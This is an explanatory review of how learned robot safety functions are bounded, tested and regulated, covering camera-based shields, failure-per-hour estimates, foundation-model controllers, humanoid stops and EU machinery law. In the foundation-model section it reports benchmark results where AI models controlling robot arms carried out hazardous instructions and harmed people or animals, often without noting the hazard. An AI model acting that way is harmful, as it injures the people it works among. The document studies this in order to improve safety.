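People also react to the robot, stepping back when they see the arm swing out or leaning in when they trust it. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a new robot plan changes how people move, which breaks a guarantee calibrated on their earlier movements. Methods that recalibrate during operation need a long warm-up before their guarantee holds. The paper instead simulates people's responses to each candidate plan, so its guarantee depends on the simulation.

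Even with exchangeable data, the probability is an average, so a region that contains the hand 95 percent of the time overall may contain it much less often for workers who crouch, if crouching is rare.

### The camera-based shield

In 2026, Thumm and colleagues used conformal regions in the SARA shield instead of regions that assume a person can move at full speed in any direction.

In the new version, a network finds 13 body joints in the images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each position is. The system combines the two views into a 3D pose. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next ten (0.4 seconds) and estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

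The calibration score is the distance between the predicted and the actual position, divided by the predicted uncertainty, so the regions grow as that uncertainty rises. If the threshold for a wrist is 8, the sphere around it has a radius of 8 centimetres when the predicted uncertainty is 1 centimetre, and 24 centimetres when a casting hides the wrist and the uncertainty rises to 3. Each joint has a separate threshold for each of the ten future poses, 130 in all, and each threshold is set for 99.99 percent coverage. The shield joins neighbouring spheres into capsules around the body parts.

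The group tested the conformal regions on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. It compared them with the motion model in the ISO 13855 standard, which starts from the current pose and lets each region grow at 2 metres per second. The median volume was 0.090 cubic metres for the conformal regions and 0.686 for the ISO model, 7.6 times as much. Smaller regions let the arm keep moving when a person is near, but they must still be large enough to contain the person.

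### From prediction errors to failures per hour

The group then estimated the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD). They define a dangerous failure as contact during a motion that the shield has approved. If the regions contain every joint and the arm stays out of the regions, contact is impossible. A dangerous failure therefore requires a prediction failure, in which at least one joint leaves its region, and the arm must also hit the person. This gives

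PFHD = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) the probability that a prediction fails and P(D | F) the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact. The shield checks every 4 milliseconds, so N is 900,000.

P(F) comes from the recorded movements of a test person, and the group puts it at 1.3 percent. If 130 regions may each miss once in 10,000 cases, the chance that at least one misses can also be as high as 1.3 percent.

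P(D | F) comes from simulation. The group took the 436 failed predictions, placed them at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a simulated arm, and started the arm at a random point in a recorded pick-and-place motion. They did this 265 billion times and counted four contacts. The observed share is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. To allow for luck, the group used the upper end of a confidence interval, which works out at about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The result is

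900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷

or one dangerous failure in about 120 years, with 99.999 percent confidence under the test conditions. This is just inside the range for PL d.

The table compares four ways of drawing the regions.

| Regions | Median volume (m³) | P(F) | Simulated contacts | PFHD, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13855 motion model | 0.686 | 0.29% | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
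| Conformal, 130 thresholds | 0.090 | 1.3% | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one common threshold | 0.413 | 0.046% | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 | 18% | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The last row is the best argument for calibration, because without calibration the same network would allow a dangerous failure about every 60 hours. The common threshold may be the better choice for a safety function, since it lowers the bound fiftyfold and its median region is still smaller than the standard model's. But its largest regions are much bigger and would stop the arm more often.

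### What the result depends on

Some of the group's choices make the estimate cautious. The group counts each check, made every 4 milliseconds, as a separate chance of failure, although the cameras deliver a new image only every 40 milliseconds and one bad prediction affects many checks. It also reduces the effective sample size because consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses.

But with P(F) at 1.3 percent, some part of the person is outside its region for about 47 seconds of every hour. The PFHD is low almost entirely because of P(D | F), the tiny probability that the arm is in the wrong place at that moment. This probability depends on where the simulation puts people. In the simulated hour, the person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, another seven seconds per hour would push the bound above the limit for PL d, and a worker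 who stood in the arm's path for the whole hour would raise it to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is PL a. The simulation also places people without regard to what they are doing, whereas a worker who reaches for a jammed casting moves toward the arm on purpose. Thumm and colleagues say the placements should mirror the expected use, so an integrator would have to repeat the calculation for each cell.

The study used data from only seven people. The networks learned from five, the thresholds come from half of the recordings of a sixth, and the test used the seventh. The 265 billion placements reuse 436 failures by this one test person, about 600 million times each. The 99.999 percent confidence accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for the possibility that the next worker moves differently. The regions missed 1.6 joint positions in 10,000, although they were calibrated to miss one, possibly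 because the test person moved differently from the calibration person.

The estimate also leaves out sudden lunges, because the group removed all test motions faster than the 2 metres per second that ISO 13855 assumes. This makes the comparison with the standard model fair, but lunges are hard to predict and give the arm little time to stop.

Finally, the bound applies to recordings from two fixed cameras. For a live test, the group used a single depth camera and a Franka arm, and the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. They did not estimate a PFHD for this setup. The software took a median of 66 milliseconds per prediction on a powerful desktop computer. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 13 centimetres in that time. The group's plans for future work include guaranteed computing times.

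### Why the bound is not enough for PL d

Thumm and colleagues call their bound "necessary but not sufficient" for performance level d (PL d), because ISO 13849-1 also sets requirements for architecture, self-tests and systematic faults. The camera system has only one channel, so it cannot meet category 3 on its own. Category 2 is simpler, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 accepts it for some robots, but it would require a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the group's bound.

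The bound also leaves very little for the rest of the safety function, because the whole chain must stay below 10⁻⁶. If the predictions account for 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, all the hardware together may contribute only 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the level of PL e. The version with one common threshold would allow the hardware a much larger share.

An assessor may also question whether this number is a PFHD, since a network's error is a systematic fault rather than a random failure. One can still assign a rate to such errors, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for software in general, but only by assuming how often each situation arises.

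### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If the guarantee holds only for inputs like those used in calibration, the obvious remedy is to stop the arm when the controller receives any other kind. Detecting such inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the stated operating conditions from inputs within them that the training data or the network covers poorly. In the bin-picking cell, a child in the hall would be the first kind, and a trained worker wearing an unusual glove would be the second. Unfamiliar inputs can also have technical causes, such as a blurred lens or a camera mount that has begun to vibrate.

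Most detectors calculate a score for each input and reject the input if its score is above a threshold. Thumm and colleagues use the score from *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024). It roughly measures whether the network's output for an input depends on aspects of its weights that the training data did not determine. If so, a slightly different training run might have produced a different output.

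A detector that stops the arm at every unfamiliar image would make the cell almost unusable. If it rejects 5 percent of images at random and each prediction needs 50 accepted images in a row, 92 percent of predictions fail. The group therefore fills the gaps with poses that the network predicted earlier. This cut the share of unusable pose histories by 24 percent but increased the average prediction error by 1.9 percent. The conformal guarantee does not cover predictions that use these filled-in poses.

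The detector separated images of people from images of tigers almost perfectly. But it caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. It classified the inputs for the other 434 as normal, and the PFHD bound did not improve.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are unavoidable with the usual detectors. These measure whether the network is uncertain or whether its internal representation of the input is unusual, not whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented the two almost identically. A detector based on these representations scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is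 perfect. Larger networks and more data did not remove the problem. By the same logic, a network trained to tell hands from castings may confidently mistake a grey, oily glove for a casting.

The opposite error is common too, since many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) therefore describes a monitor that predicts collisions directly instead of checking whether inputs are familiar. The monitor keeps learning and adjusts its conformal regions as conditions change. In tests with a small model car and a race car, it caught most collisions in time but raised more false alarms.

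### Other bounds for perception and robot behaviour

Researchers have also applied statistical bounds to the detection of people and to the learned controller itself. The usefulness of a bound depends on which error it covers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when a robot's successive plans become inconsistent. Its conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, since the calibration data contains only successful runs, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To bound missed failures, developers need examples of failure, which are expensive or dangerous to collect. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains these examples from people who point out the first unsafe moment in a run.

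The error rates are also far higher than those of safety functions. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its detector on 19 successful runs with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent. This already sets the alarm threshold at the largest of the 19 scores, so the data can't support a lower rate. An error rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 runs. Simulation can supply that many, and *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to estimate a robot's real-world success rate. But a few dozen real trials can't show whether the simulator omits an event that happens once in a million.

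For perception, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) starts from the probability that a robot detects a hazard at a given distance and calculates how reliably the robot can travel as it takes more measurements. If errors are independent, three measurements that each miss a hand one time in ten will all miss it only once in a thousand. But if the network misses the hand because it doesn't recognise the glove on it, it will probably miss it in all three.

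A low number of missed dangers can also come from a crude stopping rule. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) re-examines an earlier laboratory result in which the system missed no dangers but made false stops in 65 percent of frames. The rule used only the person's sideways position, not their distance, so it stopped the robot for people well out of reach. If the sideways positions are accurate, such a rule misses nobody the detector finds. The paper recommends separately reporting the number of misses that occur because the detector found no person, since no stopping rule can correct those.

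Retraining weakens statistical guarantees for controllers as well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a controller exceeds its safety limit by at most a small margin through K successive updates, with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the permitted chance of error per update. If δ is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 90 percent after 100 updates. To keep the total chance of error to at most one in a million over those updates, δ would have to be one in a hundred million, and the robot would need many more trial runs before each update.

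## Can robots run by foundation models, including humanoids, be guaranteed safe?

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most common kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the casting on the tray" into arm motions. A factory could use one such model for many jobs that now each need their own program. Nobody can yet prove that a foundation model always chooses safe motions. A filter or shield can still keep the arm away from people, as it can with any controller. But these robots can also cause harm without hitting anyone, and a humanoid may fall over when someone cuts its power.

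### From an image and a sentence to a motion

Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text to answer questions about images. They train it further on recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot by remote control, until it outputs motions instead of words. Some models, such as OpenVLA, output each movement as a series of codes, one at a time, as a language model outputs words. Others, such as π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into a smooth motion.

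The model usually outputs an action chunk, a short series of movements that the robot starts to execute before the model processes new observations. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) queried π0.5 ten times a second for a new chunk of 16 actions. A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres between queries, with no reaction from the model, so any system that protects people has to run faster than the model.

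The demonstrations show people completing tasks. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this training teaches a model to decline an instruction it can carry out.

### Why the methods for small controllers fail

The first obstacle to a guarantee is the models' size. π0.5 builds on a vision-language model with three billion weights. The network that Lunardi and colleagues trained to represent a safe set has roughly 70,000. They could check even that smaller network only by sampling. Large models also need powerful computers. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) notes that a high-end desktop graphics card can draw more than twice the power of a typical collaborative arm.

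Open-ended instructions cause a different problem, because a proof covers only a stated range of inputs. Joint angles have limits, but nobody can list every sentence a worker might say or every scene in which a harmless sentence becomes dangerous. Statistical methods have the same gap, since an error rate measured on "put the casting on the tray" does not cover "hold this while I loosen the clamp".

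Every new version of a model restarts the count of failure-free hours, so frequent updates invalidate whatever evidence exists. An update can also make a model more dangerous by making it more capable. When Chang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on harmless demonstrations, it completed more of their safe test tasks, but the share of hazardous episodes in which it caused harm rose from 19 to 35 percent.

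A filter avoids all three problems because its proof does not depend on how the controller chose its command.

### Safer training, or a filter?

Training on safe examples helps, but even a large increase in data can bring only a small improvement. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation and trained eight vision-language-action models on them. π0.5, the best model overall, completed 51 to 59 percent of tasks without breaking a safety rule in a group of tests where the arm had to work around a human hand holding an object. In the hardest of these tests, ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced its collisions only from 12.7 to 10 percent of trials. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions.

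Wilkinson and colleagues left the model as it was and put a filter after it. Their filter computes a new control barrier function h for each scene. Cameras and laser scanners mark every cell of a three-dimensional grid as free or occupied. A computer then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f negative everywhere and h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The solution, h, is smooth and positive throughout the free space, and nobody has to model the obstacles in advance. In one dimension, with f = −2 and walls at 0 and 0.4 metres, h = x(0.4 − x), which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them.

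The filter enforces the barrier condition 150 times a second at points spread over the whole arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around the object, so the load counts as part of the arm. The main difficulty was grid size, because each update took 262 milliseconds with 1-centimetre cells across a workspace 2.4 metres wide. Using 3-centimetre cells everywhere and 1-centimetre cells only around the task cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

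They compared four versions in 1,600 simulated episodes each, with obstacles close to the target or in the arm's path.

| Controller | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter that protects only the gripper | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| New filter, ignoring the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| New filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

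The new filter led to a third as many collisions as the earlier one but also to fewer completed tasks, so the share of tasks completed safely was about the same with both. Some tasks failed because the model kept trying to grasp an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

Collisions still occurred in 8.8 percent of episodes, although the filter comes with a proof. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the cameras missed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and flaws in how the simulator handles contact. The proof assumes the map includes every obstacle, the load stays within a known envelope, and the arm follows the commanded speeds. On a real Franka arm, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace during two pick-and-place tasks, and h stayed positive throughout. This shows the software is fast enough, but one trial cannot establish a failure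 rate.

Any such filter must also let the arm touch its target. Wilkinson and colleagues used a learned object detector to find the target and erased that region from the map of obstacles. If a worker's hand were in that region, it might be erased too. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that uses signals inside the vision-language-action model to identify the object the arm is reaching for, and treats other objects as obstacles. Both filters depend on a network to identify what the arm may touch, which puts that network in the informing role.

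### Hazards that a collision filter lets through

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of simulated safety tests, has 13 categories of hazard. They include excessive force, closeness to heat, steps in the wrong order, and contradictory or hijacked instructions. A filter that only checks distances misses many of these. In the bin-picking cell, for example:

| Hazard | Why the filter allows it | Possible safeguard |
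|---|---|---|
| A heavy casting slips and lands on a foot | The arm itself kept its distance | A gripper that holds on without power, and no carrying over people |
| A hot or sharp tool stops within reach of a hand | The arm is at rest, as the proof requires | A cover, or a larger distance for that tool |
| The arm forces the wrong part into a fixture, which cracks | The fixture is the target, so contact is allowed | A force limit and a check of the part |
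| A worker has the arm put a can of solvent on a hot plate | No motion comes near a person | A fixed list of approved tasks |

All of these safeguards are ordinary engineering, but someone has to foresee the hazard first. A robot with one job has a short list of hazards, but nobody can list every hazard for a robot that accepts any instruction.

Chang and colleagues tested whether models detect such dangers on their own, using 91 hazardous household scenes in simulation. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. They tested eight vision-language-action models, as well as twelve general vision-language models that controlled the arm by choosing from a set of simple motion commands.

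When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve general models answered yes in more than 87 percent of cases. But when the models controlled the robot arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70 percent of episodes. Overall, the twelve models refused in 27 percent of episodes, caused harm in 37 percent and failed for other reasons in the rest. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm to 30 percent. Harm was most common when the action looked harmless, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach.

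The vision-language-action models can refuse a task only by holding still, and they almost never did. Most caused less harm than the strongest general models, mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. The version of π0.5 that Cui and colleagues trained on collision-free motions caused harm in 20.9 percent of episodes, slightly more than the ordinary version. Learning to avoid obstacles evidently did not teach it to avoid other hazards, such as putting a tissue box on a lit burner.

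A factory is more orderly than a home, and an integrator can restrict the robot to reviewed instructions. This restriction removes much of the danger, but also much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

### When touching is the task

Assembly is harder to make safe than bin picking because the robot has to keep pressing and sliding parts against each other, so a safety filter can't simply forbid contact. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* explains that the usual proofs are also harder to apply, because the equations of motion change abruptly when a part goes from moving freely to touching, sticking or sliding. As a result, a single barrier function often does not remain valid throughout the task.

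Position also becomes a poor measure of safety, since a tiny error can produce a large force. Suppose a peg meets a steel edge with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre. If the arm moves all the way to a target 1 millimetre below the edge, it presses with 100 newtons. If its controller instead makes it behave like a soft spring of 1 newton per millimetre, the force is only about 1 newton, but the peg may not go in.

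According to the same survey, most learning methods for such tasks therefore output target positions, forces or stiffnesses and leave a conventional controller to compute the motor torques. That controller, or a filter on its output, can cap the contact force or the energy the arm puts into the contact.

A force limit chosen to protect the workpiece may not protect a person. If pressing a bearing into its seat takes 300 newtons, a limit low enough to protect a finger would prevent the robot from doing the job, so the integrator needs a guard or a gap too narrow for fingers. The problem would be hard to solve with better training instead, because recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce.

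### Can a language model supervise the robot?

If the controller does not recognise a dangerous instruction, another model could check the instruction before the arm moves. But this supervisor is also learned and can make the same kinds of mistakes. Cui and colleagues tested two models built for robot reasoning, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56 percent of the openly malicious instructions and 36 percent of those with a subtle trap.

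*HazardArena* (2026) compares safe and unsafe versions of similar scenes. When a vision-language model approved or blocked the robot's actions, it failed to block dangers it didn't recognize. Training the controller to refuse unsafe actions didn't solve the problem either, because the controller relied on surface patterns when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike. A model that can stop the arm performs a safety function, so someone would have to show how often it misses a danger in the factory where it will work.

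A proposal from April 2026 keeps the language model out of the running system. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, use it only at the design stage, to help turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into rules that an engineer then has to verify. The main rule is

d ≥ v_max T + 1.5 b

where d is the distance between person and robot, v_max the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T the delay from camera to stop signal, and b the braking distance. In operation, a neural network finds people in camera images and fixed code applies the rule. Two identical low-cost computers do this independently, so one can continue while the other restarts. The longest delay in the tests was 58 milliseconds.

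An engineer must check this proposed rule because the distance it requires can be too short. If a worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the arm moves at 1 metre per second and stops within 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres, the rule requires a distance of 0.45 metres. But the worker walks another 0.64 metres while the arm brakes, and the rule's factor of 1.5 allows only 0.1 metres for this. The usual separation formula gives about 1 metre, even before adding a margin for measurement error. Under the proposed rule, the arm would still be moving at about 0.7 metres per second when it hit the worker.

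Huang and colleagues also found that the system detected a stalled AI processor within about 2 milliseconds but took 2 seconds to detect a failed sensor. They did not report how often the network misses a person, which is probably the most important number for a safety case. They describe their design as a practical path toward category 3 and PL d but do not claim certification.

### How ready are these models for industry?

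In March 2026, Kube and colleagues published the broadest assessment so far. They derived 149 criteria in eleven areas from the literature on industrial robots and applied them to 324 models that can control a robot's motions. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to check each paper against each criterion separately, for a total of 48,276 decisions. They instructed it to count a criterion as met only if the paper clearly supported it.

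The highest-scoring model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12 percent of the criteria. For some of the areas, the table gives the share of models that met at least one criterion.

| Area | Models meeting at least one criterion |
|---|---|
| Adaptability and flexibility | 75.6% |
| Benchmarking and evaluation | 75.3% |
| Cost and integration | 7.1% |
| Working with people | 5.2% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% |
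| Safety and compliance | 3.4% |

Safety is the weakest area, and only eleven of the 324 models met any of its criteria. One criterion is the ability to react to hazards in real time. Only one model met it, although 81 percent of the papers contained relevant information.

These scores are probably somewhat too low, because GPT-5.1 missed about 23 percent of the criteria that an expert considered met when checking three papers by hand. A paper may also leave out safety because its authors expect the integrator to provide it. The survey shows that the models' developers have published very little that an integrator could use as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that robots with these models are dangerous.

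### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Almost every safeguard described so far relies on a robot being safe once it has stopped. A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. A 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 170 joules, whereas the SARA shield's limit for a blunt impact on the chest is 1.6 joules.

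Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined which part of a conventional stop function does not carry over to a humanoid. They built a cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carries small cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain guards the open side, and a safety controller sends the stop command by a wireless safety protocol. Engineers can rate these parts in the usual way. But the stop is then carried out by the software that keeps the robot balanced, which has no known failure rate and runs on a computer without a safety rating. In an ordinary machine, a pair of switches cuts the power instead, and in a Siemens reference design they fail dangerously only about 1.5 times in a billion hours.

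The group proposes a balanced standstill with the power on as the safe state. To test it, they interrupted communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. But twelve stops without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 22 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Stopping is also more complicated for a humanoid. It may topple if it brakes too hard, and if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The required distance increases further if the robot is walking toward the curtain.

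Once the robot stands still, it remains safe only as long as its sensors, computer and motors keep working. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend limiting its walking speed and treating a fault in the balancing software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. That protection would probably mean keeping people out of the area the robot could fall into.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a more general safe state, called a minimum risk condition, which is a stable posture that a predefined fallback controller can reach after an emergency stop. The robot must stay within the set of states from which the fallback works reliably, much as a safety filter keeps an arm within its safe set. A neural network learns to predict whether a stop would succeed from the current state, so that the robot can stop while it still can do so safely. But the prediction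 is only statistical, and Ding and colleagues note that it does not by itself supply the failure rate that a certifier needs. A robot in a posture it could hold without power, such as sitting, would be as safe as a stopped arm, but the fallback controller would still have to get it there without a fall.

ISO is working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed yet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and far fewer with standards. Until a standard specifies how to rate a stop that depends on working balance software, a manufacturer can certify the light curtain and the safety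 controller around a humanoid, but not the complete stop function.

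## Which standards and laws must a learned safety function satisfy?

No published machine safety standard yet lets manufacturers test a neural network that detects people and sell it based on the result, as they can with a light curtain. ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 set the performance level that a stop function must reach, but neither describes how to show that a trained network reaches it. Standards committees have so far offered only guidance. The European Union requires independent assessment of some learned safety functions, although there is no agreed method for it.

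Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. EU law sets general safety requirements, and committees work out the technical details in standards. Once the European Commission has listed a standard, called a harmonised standard, in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another solution, but must then demonstrate in its technical file that the machine meets those requirements.

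### Guidance without a pass mark

The main international document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not address AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. In the bin-picking cell, a network that finds the worker's hand would be inside the safety function, while a light curtain in front of a learned grasping controller would be a conventional safety function.

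TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by how well the technology fits the existing standards and by how much it can affect safety. Class I technology can meet the standards as they are. Class II technology cannot meet them fully, but engineers can name the properties it needs and methods for achieving them. For class III, no adequate methods are known. A learned curve that relates brake temperature to stopping distance might be class I, because physics explains the relationship and an engineer can check it. A network that processes images has no such explanation and is much harder to classify.

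The levels of use run from A to D. At level A, the AI works inside the safety system, and at level B, developers use it only to create that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated from the safety function and cannot affect it. A grasping controller behind a light curtain would be at level C if its motions could trigger the stop more often, and at level D if nothing it did could affect the stop.

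Where a technology can't meet existing standards directly, the report divides its development into three stages: collecting data, learning from the data and producing outputs. Engineers choose the properties each stage needs and set acceptance criteria for them. For a hand detector, they might require that the data include every type of glove in the factory and that each output arrive within 50 milliseconds.

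For AI-controlled machines, the options include a supervision function that keeps the machine's behaviour within safe limits, much like a safety filter. The report also warns against letting a safety function keep learning in use, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't comply with it and an assessor can't reject a product for violating it. It lists limited test coverage among the problems of AI and system-level testing among the possible solutions, but it doesn't set the number of tests that would be enough.

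Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is supposed to change this. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, part 1 provides requirements for the same three uses of AI and is to be applied together with existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft in spring 2026, a stage at which national standards bodies can still change the text. Voting and comments on that draft closed at ISO/IEC on 11 April. Even after publication, a technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and it would not automatically become harmonised in the EU.

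### Compulsory assessment in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its definition of a safety component includes software sold separately to perform a safety function. A company that sells only a person-detection program for other firms' robots therefore has the legal duties of a safety component manufacturer.

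For most machines, the manufacturer does its own assessment, declares that the product meets the law and attaches the CE marking. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. For products in Part B, the manufacturer may rely on its own assessment only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The assessment of products in Part A must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products.

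Part A has six categories, which the European Parliament lists in its summary of the law. Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two concern learned software:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
- machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately (the notified body then examines only that system, not the whole machine)

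The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as signed in June 2023, gives the reasons in recital 54. Such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to networks, which can make harm more likely and more severe. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.

The grounds for placing a high-risk category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The Commission can later move a category to Part B, so better standards could eventually allow manufacturers to assess learned safety functions themselves.

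Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer with such a certificate can obtain a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety from a notified body.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

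The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers networks that continue to learn while the machine is in use. But most networks in industry are frozen, meaning their weights stay the same after training until someone installs a new version. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the phrase covers these too.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the narrow view that a fully trained system that no longer evolves is outside the category. The wording supports this. The German version of a related requirement, quoted in Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), uses the present tense for control systems whose behaviour or logic "sich [...] selbst entwickelt" ("develops itself"). Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties.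 If all trained networks were self-evolving, the legislators could have written only "machine learning".

The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broad view. It argues that a frozen network's behaviour evolved during training, and that the system's capacity to adapt matters, not when it learned. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on. But the legislators' reasons support its conclusion, because a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning and depends as much on its data.

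Both sides can also cite recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that a frozen network can no longer learn. Supporters of the broad reading can reply that the network fails the second condition, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense, and that the exclusion is meant for conventional code.

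The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but under it the compulsory assessment would apply to almost no products. DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of the German accident insurers, holds as a principle that continuously learning systems must have no dangerous influence on safety functions. If other test bodies adopt the same principle, hardly any manufacturer will submit a safety function that keeps learning.

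How much the dispute matters depends on how the network is sold. Part B of Annex I includes protective devices that detect people, so a person-detector sold separately is on the list under either reading, but robot cells as such are not.

| Product with a frozen network | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person-detector sold separately | Notified body always required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover everything |
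| Person-detector that a robot manufacturer builds into its own cell | Notified body required, for the detector only | Manufacturer assesses it alone |
| Grasping network without a safety function | Manufacturer assesses it alone | Manufacturer assesses it alone |

No harmonised standard covers AI yet, so a notified body must assess the separate detector in any case. The dispute therefore mainly affects companies that develop a detector for their own machines.

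The editorial group that the Commission set up to write a guide to the regulation has struggled with AI safety functions. In November 2025, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported that its 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions and safety software would have draft texts by 12 January 2026. In April 2026, the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026) cited a "wide variety of positions". The subgroup's leader had written a base proposal for comment, and further meetings were due in June and July.

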